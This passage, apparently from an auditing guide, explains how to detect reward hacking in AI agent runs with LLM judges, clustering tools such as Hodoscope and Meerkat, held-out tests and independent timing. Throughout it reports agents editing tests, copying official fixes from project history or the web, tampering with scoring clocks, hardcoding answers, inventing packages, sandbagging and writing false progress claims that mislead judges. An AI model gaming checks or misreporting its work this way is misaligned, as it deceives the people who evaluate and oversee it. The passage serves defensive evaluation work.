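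People then labelled 31 runs, most of them deliberately hard. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of the 25 clear cases. When the two judges agreed with each other, they were wrong in 5 of 23 cases. Because the runs were mostly hard, we can infer little about ordinary runs from these figures, but they show that two models can make the same mistake.

When revising the judge's rubric, the auditor should look for groups of similar errors and correct the rule that caused them, because adding an exception for every mistake makes a rubric that fits only the old cases. The auditor should also repeat the tests after changing the model behind the judge, since another model may apply the same rubric differently.

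CAISI's finished system averages three judges' confidence scores, each from 1 to 10, and reports cases that average at least 5. A run scored 9, 7 and 2 averages 6 and counts as a detection, while a run scored 9, 2 and 2 averages 4.3 and does not. Averaging protects against one judge's mistakes, but it can also exclude an exploit that only one judge caught. An auditor with enough time could also read the cases that only one judge scored highly.

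### What CAISI found in its own tests

CAISI used this judge on old evaluation logs that it had collected for other purposes. People checked every successful case below.

| Benchmark | What the agent did | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 bug repairs | Read a newer version of the code that contained the repair | o3: 2 |
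| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly repairing the bug | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench, 15 tasks on known software vulnerabilities | Produced the required effect, such as a crashed server, without using the vulnerability | Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o; 4.8 percent of logs |

Five models attempted each SWE-bench task once, producing 2,490 logs, so o4-mini's five cases are 0.2 percent of the total. An auditor who read 100 logs at random would most likely have seen none of these cases. CAISI warns that its judge may have missed others, so Hamin and Edelman give the percentages as lower bounds.

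On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same few tasks, which suggests that those tasks have loopholes that need repair, whatever the models' tendencies. On SWE-bench, only o4-mini passed tests with code that did not properly fix the bug. This looks more like a tendency of that model, although five cases are too few to be sure.

Some behaviour in the logs never affected a score. On Cybench, every model tried at least once to guess the secret answer from hints in the task, and no guess succeeded. Opus 4 looked at later changes in a project's history but never at the fix for the bug it was working on. A search limited to successful runs would have left out nearly all of this.

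### MALT: a test set for judges

CAISI could measure how often its judge's flags were correct, but measuring recall requires transcripts whose exploits are already known. In 2025, METR built such a collection, MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), which contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. METR labelled them for reward hacking, *sandbagging* (deliberately doing worse than one can) and related behaviour.

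| Part of the collection | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Labelled behaviour, checked by people | 1,676 |
| Benign, checked by people | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign, not thoroughly checked | 8,229 |

Most of the 1,676 transcripts with labelled behaviour are artificial. METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them or hold back in 1,505 runs, then had another model remove mentions of these instructions from the reasoning. Prompting models to reward hack did not work well, so the 103 examples of reward hacking are natural. METR found them through unusual scores, searches for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and automated classification. A person then reviewed each one.

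METR estimates that 6 percent of the labels in the unchecked part are wrong, or about 490 transcripts. That is several times the number of confirmed reward hacks, although many of the errors may concern other behaviour. A perfect detector for all the labelled behaviour, run on this part, would correctly flag the mislabelled transcripts but appear to have a false positive rate of 6 percent. METR therefore tested its judges only on transcripts that people had checked.

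The judges scored each piece of a transcript from 0 to 10. The best judge for reward hacking, GPT-5, reached an AUROC of 0.96, and the best for sandbagging reached 0.91. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the best judges caught 87 percent of reward hacks and 78 percent of sandbagging. METR chose 5 percent because its staff could review about that share of runs during an evaluation.

The 87 percent is uncertain because it is based on only about 100 reward hacks, which gives a Wilson interval of about 79 to 92 percent. The examples also lack variety, since 44 come from OpenAI's o3. A judge that recognises patterns typical of o3 could do well on MALT but badly elsewhere.

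METR found its examples through scores, keywords and classifiers, so the 87 percent that a judge caught is a share of only the reward hacks these methods found. Recall on all exploits is probably lower. METR saw a sign of this when it evaluated GPT-5 and other methods turned up a few obvious reward hacks that its judges had not flagged.

METR describes an obvious miss by a judge built on o4-mini. An agent had to make a program run faster, and it altered the clock that the scoring script used. The judge gave this run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with timers. An auditor who read only this fluent, specific explanation would have had no reason to doubt it.

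The judges rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, so moving the threshold from 5 to 3 would change little. An auditor who wants higher recall has to change the prompt or add another judge. Results also got worse when METR included runs with other kinds of bad behaviour. Judges looking for reward hacking often flagged sandbagging instead, which METR attributes to a prompt that wasn't specific enough. Real records contain all these kinds of behaviour, so a test that leaves them out is easier than a real audit.

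### What detectors read

A detector can score well without relying on the evidence an auditor would want it to use. Belenky and colleagues tested a probe after removing the agents' natural-language reasoning, leaving the tool calls and terminal output. Its AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.621, and its recall at a 5 percent false positive rate fell from 83 to 9 percent, because it had been relying mostly on what the agents wrote about their work.

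Part of the fall could come from unfamiliar input rather than a lack of evidence in the actions, because the encoder was trained on transcripts that included reasoning. Belenky and colleagues trained a second encoder on actions alone, and the AUROC rose to 0.763, with 23 percent recall. They conclude that actions carry a real but weak signal. However, Terminal-Wrench's own judges still scored 0.917 without the reasoning, so a good deal of evidence must remain in the actions, and the small encoder misses most of it.

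Belenky and colleagues measured how much each step mattered by deleting one action at a time and recording the change in the probe's score. More than half of the total effect came from the first fifth of the transcript, often from steps in which the agent inspected the program that would check its work. The hacks that the action-only encoder missed consisted mostly of ordinary file browsing. An auditor who sees an agent inspect a checker should read further but not count the inspection itself as an exploit, since a careful engineer may do the same for good reasons.

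Judges are also sensitive to talk about hacking. Belenky and colleagues gave their judge runs in which an agent was told to hack but earned no reward by hacking. The judge's median suspicion score for these runs was 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for ordinary runs. Some of these agents may have tried to hack and failed, but about half solved the task legitimately. Belenky and colleagues think the judge was right to flag the adversarial context, but for an auditor counting exploits, the flagged runs with legitimate solutions would be false positives.

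In METR's results on MALT, hiding the agent's reasoning made little difference to the detection of reward hacking, probably because the hack was visible in the agent's code. This result is tentative because only some of the reward hacks had visible reasoning to begin with. Hiding the reasoning clearly hurt the detection of sandbagging, which may leave no other trace. How much an auditor loses without reasoning text seems to depend on whether the exploit is visible in the work itself.

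Sometimes the full transcript isn't enough either. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task description, transcript and outcome for a sample of exploits and innocent runs from 26 tasks. The model missed 65 percent of the exploits and wrongly flagged 62.5 percent of the innocent runs, which is worse than guessing. The contrast with MALT probably comes from the labels. METR labels attempts, which are usually visible in a transcript, while *BenchShield* also considers whether the attempt affected the reward, which may depend on facts stored outside the transcript.

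Its final labels draw on several sources. The transcript shows what the agent tried, the grader's code shows which attempts could affect the score, and the outcome record shows whether this one did. The task's configuration shows whether the environment offered the opportunity. The support agent's judge needs the rating formula to decide whether a false note affected the agent's rating.

### Judges that accept the agent's account

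Reasoning text can also mislead a judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this on 800 transcripts of agents using websites. The researchers rewrote only the agents' reasoning, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged, so any change in the verdict had to come from the text. In one case, an agent booking a hotel clicked on 31 March instead of 30 March, and the judge noticed the error. When the researchers changed the reasoning to claim that the date was correct, the same judge declared the task a success, although the screenshots still showed the wrong date.

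The researchers tested nine models as judges. False claims of progress misled the judges most. When GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V were the judges, these claims increased the share of failed runs judged successful by 20 to 30 percentage points. A confident style alone had a smaller effect. A judge's accuracy on the original transcripts poorly predicted how well it resisted these manipulations, so an auditor can't rely on an ordinary validation score to rule out this weakness.

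These judges were deciding whether an agent had completed its task, not looking for exploits, but the problem also applies to the support agent's closing notes. A judge that accepts "customer confirmed the fix" because the agent wrote it makes the same mistake as the supervisor. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ for newer ones.

Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning made the manipulation less effective. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rise in wrongly approved runs shrank from 27 points to 18, and with Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini it shrank from 7.5 points to 3. For Pixtral, a smaller model, the rise fell only from 36 to 32. Having judges list the key points of the task and check each one helped less consistently. When judges became harder to mislead, they often also recognised fewer of the runs that had really succeeded.

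A stronger remedy is to require support for each claim from evidence that the agent did not write. The auditor could require the support agent's judge to cite the customer's message before accepting a claimed confirmation, and the payment system's entry before accepting a claimed refund. The auditor can also run the judge twice, once with the agent's reasoning and notes and once without, and read the tickets where the verdicts differ. If the judge approves a ticket only when it sees the reasoning and notes, a person should check whether anything else in the record supports the approval.

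## Searching records for exploits nobody has described

Suppose the support agent starts marking complaints as spam. This closes them without a reply and raises the agent's count of closed tickets. The company's judge looks only for manual links, billing tickets and false confirmations, so it finds nothing wrong. Asking a judge whether the agent did anything improper may not help either, because marking spam is a normal part of the job.

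*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives a real example from SWE-bench, a bug-repair benchmark. In some copies of its tasks, the project's change history included later versions that contained the repair. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a step in which an agent looked through this history to get the fix, and Opus called it "a routine investigation step". When they described the exploit and asked again, Opus recognised the problem. They tried this on only one step with one judge, so the result doesn't show how often judges make this mistake. But good programmers also read a project's history, so a judge can't object to the step unless it knows that this history contains the answer.

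An auditor can look for unknown exploits by comparing groups of runs, by reading many transcripts together, or by starting from results that look odd.

### Comparing groups of runs

An exploit is often more common in one group of runs than in another, for example because a new model uses it and an older one doesn't. Hodoscope, a tool by Zhong and colleagues, finds such differences, and a person then decides whether they matter. Suppose the router company put a new model behind its agent in April and wants to compare April's runs with those of February and March.

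1. **Summarise each action.** A language model reads each tool call and its result, then writes one line about what the agent did and one about why. It leaves out names and other details of the task. "Marked ticket 731 as spam" becomes "Marked a complaint as spam, for closing it without a reply". Without this step, the tool might group actions by router model instead of by what the agent did.
2. **Embed the summaries.** Another model turns each summary into an embedding of 3,072 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
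3. **Draw a map.** A technique called t-SNE reduces each list to two coordinates and tries to keep similar actions close together.
4. **Compare densities.** At each point on the map, the tool estimates how concentrated each group's actions are and calculates

   difference = density in this group − average density in the other groups

   If a small area contains 6 percent of April's actions, 3 percent of March's and 1 percent of February's, the difference for April is 4 percentage points. The tool colours such areas red.
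5. **Read the actions in the red areas.** The reviewer can click on points or follow a suggested order. The order starts with the action where the difference is largest, then repeatedly picks the action with the highest value of

   score = weight for the density difference × distance to the nearest action already picked

   The distance term keeps the reviewer from reading twenty examples of the same behaviour.

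April's red areas might contain the spam markings, but they might also contain a harmless new habit, such as checking the warranty before every reply.

Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope to find a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that removes most of the code from a real project and asks an agent to rewrite it. They compared 15 models and saw an unusually dense cluster of history lookups from MiniMax-M2.5. The agent was copying the original code, which was still in the project's history. OpenHands, which runs Commit0 as part of a wider index of coding agents, then gave agents a copy of the project without its history. Neubig (2026) published the results before and after this repair in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*.

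| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the flaw inflated the scores of at least five models. The evidence is strongest for MiniMax-M2.5, because 163 of its 940 actions matched their pattern for exploiting the history. The evidence for the other four is weaker. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark had 16 tasks. If so, each of these four models lost only two tasks, which can happen by chance when a model is run again.

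The researchers also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed exploit. They did this for Commit0 and for two sets of runs whose exploits were already known.

| Runs | Share of actions that were exploits | First exploit in Hodoscope's order | First exploit in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 on Commit0 | 17.3% | 1st | 6th |
| GPT-5 on ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4th | 91st |
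| iQuest-Coder-V1 on SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3rd | 29th |

These figures are averages over ten repetitions, and they mean the reviewer reads 6 to 23 times fewer actions than when reading at random. The reduction is for finding one example, not all of them, and it assumes that the reviewer recognises the exploit on sight. Random reading is also a weak baseline. On Commit0, it would have needed only six actions to find an example.

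Comparing the groups made little difference on Commit0 and SWE-bench. When the researchers used only the density within the group, the first exploit still ranked 1st on Commit0 and 4th on SWE-bench, but it fell to 62nd on ImpossibleBench. Removing the summaries hurt most on SWE-bench, where the first exploit fell from 3rd to 31st. Running the whole procedure on 11,855 actions cost about 35 dollars, and older, weaker models did the summarising and embedding about as well.

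Hodoscope can miss an exploit that occurs in only one or two runs, because a few points don't form a visible cluster. A map can also reflect differences unrelated to behaviour. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) sorted 923 written summaries of cheating by technique. A simple classifier correctly identified which model had written a summary from its embedding 36 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for always guessing the most common model. The researchers therefore rewrote every summary into the same four fields (what the agent accessed, how it matched that to the task, what it did and how it disguised this) before grouping them. Having one model write all the summaries, as Hodoscope does, should also reduce this problem.

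### Reading many transcripts together

Some exploits are invisible in any single run. Suppose the support agent closes three tickets from the same customer with these notes:

| Ticket | Closing note |
|---|---|
| 611 | Continued in ticket 640 |
| 640 | Continued in ticket 655 |
| 655 | Continued in ticket 611 |

Each note looks like sensible housekeeping on its own, but together they show that the agent closed all three tickets and nobody is working on the complaint. A judge that reads one transcript at a time would probably approve them all.

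*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, presents Meerkat, a tool for this kind of search. The auditor writes a rule that the records should satisfy, such as "every complaint closed as continued elsewhere is open or solved in another ticket". Meerkat embeds the transcripts and groups related ones into nested clusters. It then gives the rule, the transcripts and the clusters to an AI agent, which follows up suspicions and compares transcripts. The agent returns a verdict on the whole collection, a suspicion score for each transcript, and sets of transcripts that together break the rule, which in the example would be tickets 611, 640 and 655.

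Meerkat requires the auditor to know what should be true, but not how the system might violate it. It is therefore less open-ended than Hodoscope but more open-ended than a judge with a list of known exploits.

Stein and colleagues first tested whether Meerkat could find people misusing a model. Each test collection contained a harmful request split into six innocent-looking ones, spread over separate conversations. The researchers hid these six among 20 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. They measured *average precision*, which rewards a search for ranking real cases near the top. It is the average of the precision values at each real case in the ranked list. If the only two real cases are 1st and 4th, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75.

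In the larger biology collections, a judge that read one conversation at a time had an average precision near zero, while Meerkat, using the model Qwen3.5, reached 0.142. Only about 1 percent of the conversations were harmful, so Meerkat's result is much better than a random order, but the auditor would still read many innocent conversations. Deliberate disguise can make the search nearly useless. In one test on ten collections, it reduced average precision from 0.10 to 0.01.

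Results also vary from one search to the next. On a hard case, Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat ten times at each of four levels of reasoning effort. It ranked the conversations better than chance in one of the ten runs at the lowest level and in five at the highest, which used 13 times as much reasoning text. A single search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to find, and auditors should repeat it.

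Meerkat's gain was smaller for exploits by the AI system itself. On collections of 10 to 100 ImpossibleBench transcripts, it consistently beat a judge that read the transcripts one by one, but that judge was already fairly good because most of these exploits are visible in a single run. An agent that searched the transcripts without Meerkat's clusters often failed, especially in larger collections.

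Stein and colleagues then searched real benchmark records and checked the findings by hand. Among 464 successful runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, they found 16 (3.4 percent) in which the agent had cheated, for example by looking up a published solution. That is about four times as many cases as earlier audits had found, though the choice of models and runs may explain part of the increase. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) uses a broader definition of cheating that includes failed attempts and searches that name the puzzle, so its figures aren't comparable with the 3.4 percent.

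Stein and colleagues also examined 364 runs from the top-ranked entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In this case they blame the developers, whose scaffolding gave the model instruction files. For two tasks, these files clearly contained the exact answers. When the researchers replaced the results of all runs that referred to the files with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the top entry's score fell from 81.8 to 71.7 percent and its rank fell to 14th. This estimate may overstate the effect because it treats every run that mentioned the files as suspect.

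A simpler approach is to give a language model a handful of transcripts at once and ask which ones stand out. The detector in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* works this way. Its prompt includes an instruction to describe any hacking "in your own words", so the detector can report an exploit that nobody has listed. But only a few transcripts fit into one prompt, so tickets 611 and 640 may end up in different batches.

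### Starting from odd outcomes

An auditor can also start from the results and read only the runs whose outcome needs an explanation.

**Unusually high scores can be a sign of an exploit.** *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) had a language model write programs for a cloud-scheduling task. The researchers read the results by hand and found programs that looked for the scoring code and used it to pick the best of several answers. Genuine solutions scored up to about 0.01 and hacked ones typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This filter misses hacks with modest scores and would throw out a real breakthrough, so in an audit it's better to use the threshold to choose which programs to read.

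**Answers too similar to the official one**

In September 2025, Jacob Kahn posted *Repo state loopholes during agentic evaluation* on SWE-bench's public issue tracker. He reported that agents could read future versions of the projects they were repairing. This was the first account of the history exploit that Opus later failed to recognise. Members of the benchmark's team said they had read many transcripts without noticing it, and that only recent models seemed to use it.

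An agent that copies a future fix may submit code identical to the official solution, and a program can check for this. In November 2025, SWE-bench (2025) measured how often each entry on its leaderboard matched the official code exactly, ignoring comments. Excluding one entry, Honeycomb, which matched on 78.7 percent of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the average was 6.7 percent and the highest was 13 percent. Some matches are innocent, because a small bug may have only one obvious fix.

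Honeycomb was a false alarm. Its file contained answers to 2,236 tasks instead of 500, and the match rate on the 500 that counted was 3.2 percent. The extra answers were probably official solutions included by mistake. The team decided to question any future entry with a match rate above 20 percent. That threshold would catch wholesale copying, but an agent could copy the fix in dozens of the 500 tasks and stay below it. The two cases that CAISI confirmed for o3 would not have noticeably changed the match rate.

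**Unusually short runs** are worth reading, but a long run isn't evidence of honest work. Before Commit0 was repaired, MiniMax-M2.5 finished in about six minutes, less than half the time of any other affected model, so anyone looking for unusually quick successes would have noticed it. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, the slowest of the five affected models, also lost points after the repair, and DeepSeek's model became faster.

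**Success on impossible tasks.** Any pass on ImpossibleBench, which Zhong and Raghunathan helped create, reveals an exploit, even if nobody knows how the agent did it. To find out how, Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope to compare GPT-5's actions on the impossible tasks with its actions on the original ones. They read 12 actions and found that GPT-5 had edited tests, added special cases for them, and stored hidden information so that the program would give the answers the tests expected.

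Deployed systems sometimes get impossible tasks by accident, as when the support agent has to pay a refund while the refund tool is down. Any such ticket that the agent closed during the outage needs an explanation. The auditor has to confirm that the task was impossible, since a colleague may have paid the refund by hand. This check can't find exploits that the agent uses only when the tools are working.

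### When every run uses the same exploit

Comparing groups won't reveal an exploit that all of them use equally often. If the agent was already marking complaints as spam in February and March, April's map will show nothing unusual. The outcomes won't look odd either, because the inflated result will be the normal one. On Commit0, the exploit stood out only because MiniMax-M2.5 used it much more than other models did.

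For a different comparison, the auditor can run the same model on several benchmarks, as Zhong and colleagues suggest, since a flaw in one should lead to behaviour that is missing from the others. The router company could compare the agent with its human staff, or with the agent's own work in a queue where closed tickets don't count towards its score. If the agent marks far fewer complaints as spam in that queue, the auditor should read the complaints it marked as spam in the main queue.

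Auditors can also examine the environment instead of the runs. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) presents BenchJack, an AI agent that inspects a benchmark for flaws and builds a working exploit to prove they are real. BenchJack must start the benchmark normally and use only the information and actions available to a tested model. This method works even if no run looks unusual, but it shows only that an exploit is possible. The auditor still has to search the records to see whether any run used it.

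The auditor can also close a suspected route and run the tasks again. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain did this at the coding-tool company Cursor with SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark of real bugs. An AI auditor first read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 without being told which had passed. It judged that in 63 percent of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. In most of these cases, the agent had found the fix on the public web. Jain then removed the project history, blocked most internet access and repeated the test.

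| Model | Normal environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

For the older Opus 4.6, the difference was less than one point. Auditors also shouldn't treat the share of runs with an exploit as the amount by which the score is inflated. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63 percent of its successes, or about 55 percent of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points. It could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer.

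### Turning a discovery into a rule

Once a person has confirmed a new exploit, the auditor can add it to the list of known ones and give its judge a definition and examples, as for any other judge. For the spam markings, the definition might be: "The agent marked a message as spam although the sender is a registered customer describing a fault." A definition that covered every spam marking would be simpler, but most of the messages it flagged would be real spam.

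*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models from the company Poolside, reports that all four of the developers' agent benchmarks were open to exploits, because models could find solutions in the project history or by searching the web. The developers removed the history, reran the tests, and wrote a judge to detect these specific exploits. They applied the judge to every evaluation run in the report, also reviewed the results by hand, and found no significant reward hacking.

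The rule should describe what makes the action an exploit, not just the route the agent took. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how, after the local history was cleaned up, agents looked for the original project on GitHub, a public website for code. A rule about obtaining the official solution from any source would cover both routes, while one about reading local history would have missed the GitHub searches.

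An exploit can also return after somebody has repaired it. SWE-bench's maintainers removed the future versions from their task files, but copies downloaded earlier still contained them. The first evaluation of iQuest-Coder-V1 used such outdated copies, and so did Cursor. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that the public files of SWE-Bench Pro could still contain future versions. The rule should therefore stay in use after the repair.

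Adding examples to a judge's instructions doesn't always improve the judge. Zhong and colleagues picked six actions they had found with Hodoscope on ImpossibleBench and added them to a general prompt about cheating. For GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684. For GPT-5.4-mini, a much stronger one, it fell from 0.967 to 0.926, and recall at a 5 percent false positive rate fell from 86 to 58 percent. They suspect that the examples made the stronger judge focus on those patterns. They tried only one set of examples, so a different set might have done less harm. An auditor can avoid the risk by giving the examples to a separate judge and leaving the general judge's prompt unchanged.

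## Checking the work itself

Sometimes an auditor can't rely on the transcript of a run. The developer may have deleted it, a contract may keep it private, or the agent may have written a confident but false account in it. The auditor can still test the files, figures and settings that the agent left behind. Even when the transcript is usable, these checks can show whether a judge was right to flag the run.

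The numbers in this example are invented. The router company asks a coding agent to make its refund calculator faster without changing the results. The agent reports that all 40 tests pass and that a calculation now takes 20 milliseconds instead of 200. The company has the code from before and after the change, but no transcript.

### Comparing files before and after

The auditor starts with the *diff*, a line-by-line list of the differences between two versions of a set of files. The earlier version should come from a copy that the agent couldn't change. A diff can run to thousands of lines, so the auditor should first read changes to the tests, the grading code, and settings such as time limits or lists of tests to skip, because these determine whether the work counts as successful.

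In the refund example, the diff shows one changed test. It used to require a refund of exactly €49.90 for an order with a €10 discount, and now it accepts any refund above zero. The auditor restores the original test and runs all 40 tests on the new code. This time 39 pass, and the restored test fails because the new code ignores the discount and refunds €59.90.

An edited test proves little on its own, because programmers often edit tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) by coding agents, and about half of those that changed code also changed tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which people working without agents modified and deleted existing tests more often than people working with them. The auditor therefore has to check whether the new test still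 rejects the wrong answers the old one rejected, and whether a change in the company's rules justified the edit. For example, €59.90 would be correct if the company had abolished the discount that week.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming-contest problems in folders where the agents could edit the tests. Google's Gemini CLI deleted the testing script in five runs, each time after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. In another run, it removed the script's time limit before its final test, although its solution also passed the original script. Gabor and colleagues counted only the edit as reward hacking. An automatic alarm for changed test files would have flagged all six runs.

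As with other attempted exploits, the auditor should record a forbidden test edit separately from its effect. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any such edit as hacking, even when the final answer is correct. That makes sense for measuring whether models obey a rule, but a company deciding whether to keep the code also needs to know whether it works.

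New files can matter as much as changed ones. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents on four small software projects, each of which needed a package that the agents couldn't legitimately obtain. One package, for example, was on a private server for which the agents had no password. An honest agent would have reported that it couldn't set up the project. But when an agent called SetupX had no rule against replacing packages, the tests passed in all 16 runs, which was possible only if the agent had invented a replacement or changed the tests. When its instructions included an explicit rule, the tests still passed in 15 of 24 runs.

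To catch packages that the agent has replaced, an auditor can compare every installed package with a copy from its official source. Rebuilding the project on a clean machine also helps because it discards any changes the agent made outside the submitted files, but it won't expose a replacement that the agent saved inside the project.

### Running fresh tests

*Held-out tests* are tests that the agent never saw. The auditor can write them from the original requirements or use past cases with known answers. The tests need checking too, because honest work will fail a test for something nobody asked for. If a trusted solution exists, it should pass every test.

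For the refund calculator, the auditor draws 50 past orders at random and gets the correct refunds from the accounts department. The old code calculates all 50 correctly. The new code gets 38 right, or 76 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval of 63 to 86 percent. Of the 12 wrong refunds, 11 are for discounted orders and one is a cent too low because of rounding.

| Check on the new refund code (invented numbers) | Result |
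|---|---|
| Tests as the agent left them | 40 of 40 pass |
| Original tests | 39 of 40 pass |
| Held-out orders | 38 of 50 correct |

The fault would have looked minor from the original tests alone, because only one of them involved a discount. The held-out orders show that the fault affects about a fifth of refunds. The 11 wrong refunds on discounted orders match the requirement that the agent removed from the test, while the rounding error looks like an ordinary bug.

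Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, use the difference between the two pass rates as their measure of reward hacking:

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

For the refund calculator, the gap is 100 − 76 = 24 percentage points. SpecBench contains 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database. Its visible tests check features one at a time, and its held-out tests combine them without adding new requirements. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the held-out ones. One agent, asked to build a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), instead submitted a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks whose reference solutions had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with over 25,000.

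The table of answers is clearly an exploit, but Zhao and colleagues' measure also counts honest failures. Combining features is harder than building them separately, and the gap was larger for weaker models, as we would expect if many of the failures came from a lack of skill. The same problem affects *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which reports that 73.8 percent of attempts to speed up programs for graphics chips improved the visible score without improving performance on the real tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) more cautiously says that passing visible tests but failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking.

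Gabor and colleagues' results support this caution. They examined 14 solutions that passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test:

| What the code did | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking, such as storing the expected answers | 7 |
| Used a rule of thumb that didn't solve the general problem | 3 |
| Solved the problem correctly but too slowly | 3 |
| Missed an unusual case | 1 |

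After a held-out test fails, someone has to read the code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signs of code written to fit the visible tests, such as special treatment for a test's file name, sample input or expected text. A language model can do some of this reading without a transcript. Gabor and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the problem and the final code, and on problems with clear requirements it raised one false alarm and missed no known case of reward hacking. However, they had only 12 known cases, and they didn't manually review every solution that all their detectors had passed.

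Bad code can also pass held-out tests. Three of Claude Code's rule-of-thumb solutions passed both sets of tests because neither set contained the inputs on which the solutions would fail. In ordinary software the gaps can be much larger. Moran found that existing tests ran only 27 percent of the Python lines that agents had changed, and none of the changed lines in 64.8 percent of the Python pull requests. Before relying on a pass, an auditor should check which changed lines the tests run and write new tests for the rest.

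### Recomputing reported figures

Agents also produce reports, and the auditor can check the figures in them against the raw data. The auditor should get that data from the system that recorded it, since the agent may have left rows out of its own spreadsheet.

Suppose the support agent reports that it resolved May's complaints in an average of 4 hours. The ticket system contains 100 complaints for that month, again invented. Eighty took 4 hours each, and 20 that customers reopened took 34 hours each. The average is therefore

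(80 × 4 + 20 × 34) / 100 = 10 hours

The agent's figure is correct only for the 80 complaints that nobody reopened. The auditor should check whether the instructions allowed that choice, and whether earlier months' reports reflect the same choice.

Recomputing a figure won't reveal a fault in how it was measured. Matter describes how the developers of SetupX compared two checks for missing packages. About 90 percent of the projects passed a check that only read the code, but just 38 percent passed when a computer tried to load the packages. An auditor who repeated the first check would have got about 90 percent again. It's therefore worth measuring at least a sample in a different way. For the support agent, the auditor could phone 20 customers and ask whether their routers work.

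### Tracing where an answer came from

An agent's answer can be correct but copied, and an unexplained detail in it can reveal the source. One of Gabor and colleagues' contest problems asked for any pair of numbers that met certain conditions. A huge number of pairs were valid for the input 1, but the test accepted only (20250126, 1). A program that returns exactly this pair almost certainly took it from the test. The test was also flawed, because it rejected valid answers.

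Researchers can also plant such details in advance. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) places traps in 89 command-line tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, without a judge interpreting its behaviour. A company could do the same by putting a harmless fake entry in a file that its agent has no reason to open. If the entry later appears in the agent's work, the agent probably read the file. This method only detects the use of planted material, and an auditor can't use it on finished runs. For those, the auditor has to look for accidental clues, such as a spelling mistake that also appears in the official solution. A match between two short pieces of code is weaker evidence, as with SWE-bench's bug fixes.

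The auditor should also trace any proof the agent supplies to its source. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 describes an agent that gave a screenshot of a mock application as proof of its work on the real one. A reviewer who looked only at the screenshot could easily have accepted it. The auditor should open the real application and repeat the action, or check whether the application's records contain what the screenshot shows.

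METR collected this and other incidents from public documents, private reports by AI companies and its own tests. It concluded that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or to appear to have completed them (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

### Measuring speed with an independent clock

The auditor times both versions of the refund calculator on the same machine, using a separate program to start and stop the clock. The old code takes 200 milliseconds and the new code takes 20, so the agent reported the speed accurately. But the new code is fast mainly because it doesn't look up discounts. When a programmer restores the lookup, the calculation takes 160 milliseconds, so the real speedup is a factor of 200/160 = 1.25 instead of 10.

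Speed claims have caused the most trouble with *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics chips and do much of the calculation in AI systems. Agents that write kernels usually score higher for faster ones. *CANN Bench* (2026) requires the evaluator to control the whole measurement, and *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs the clock and the accuracy check in separate processes that the agent's code can't reach.

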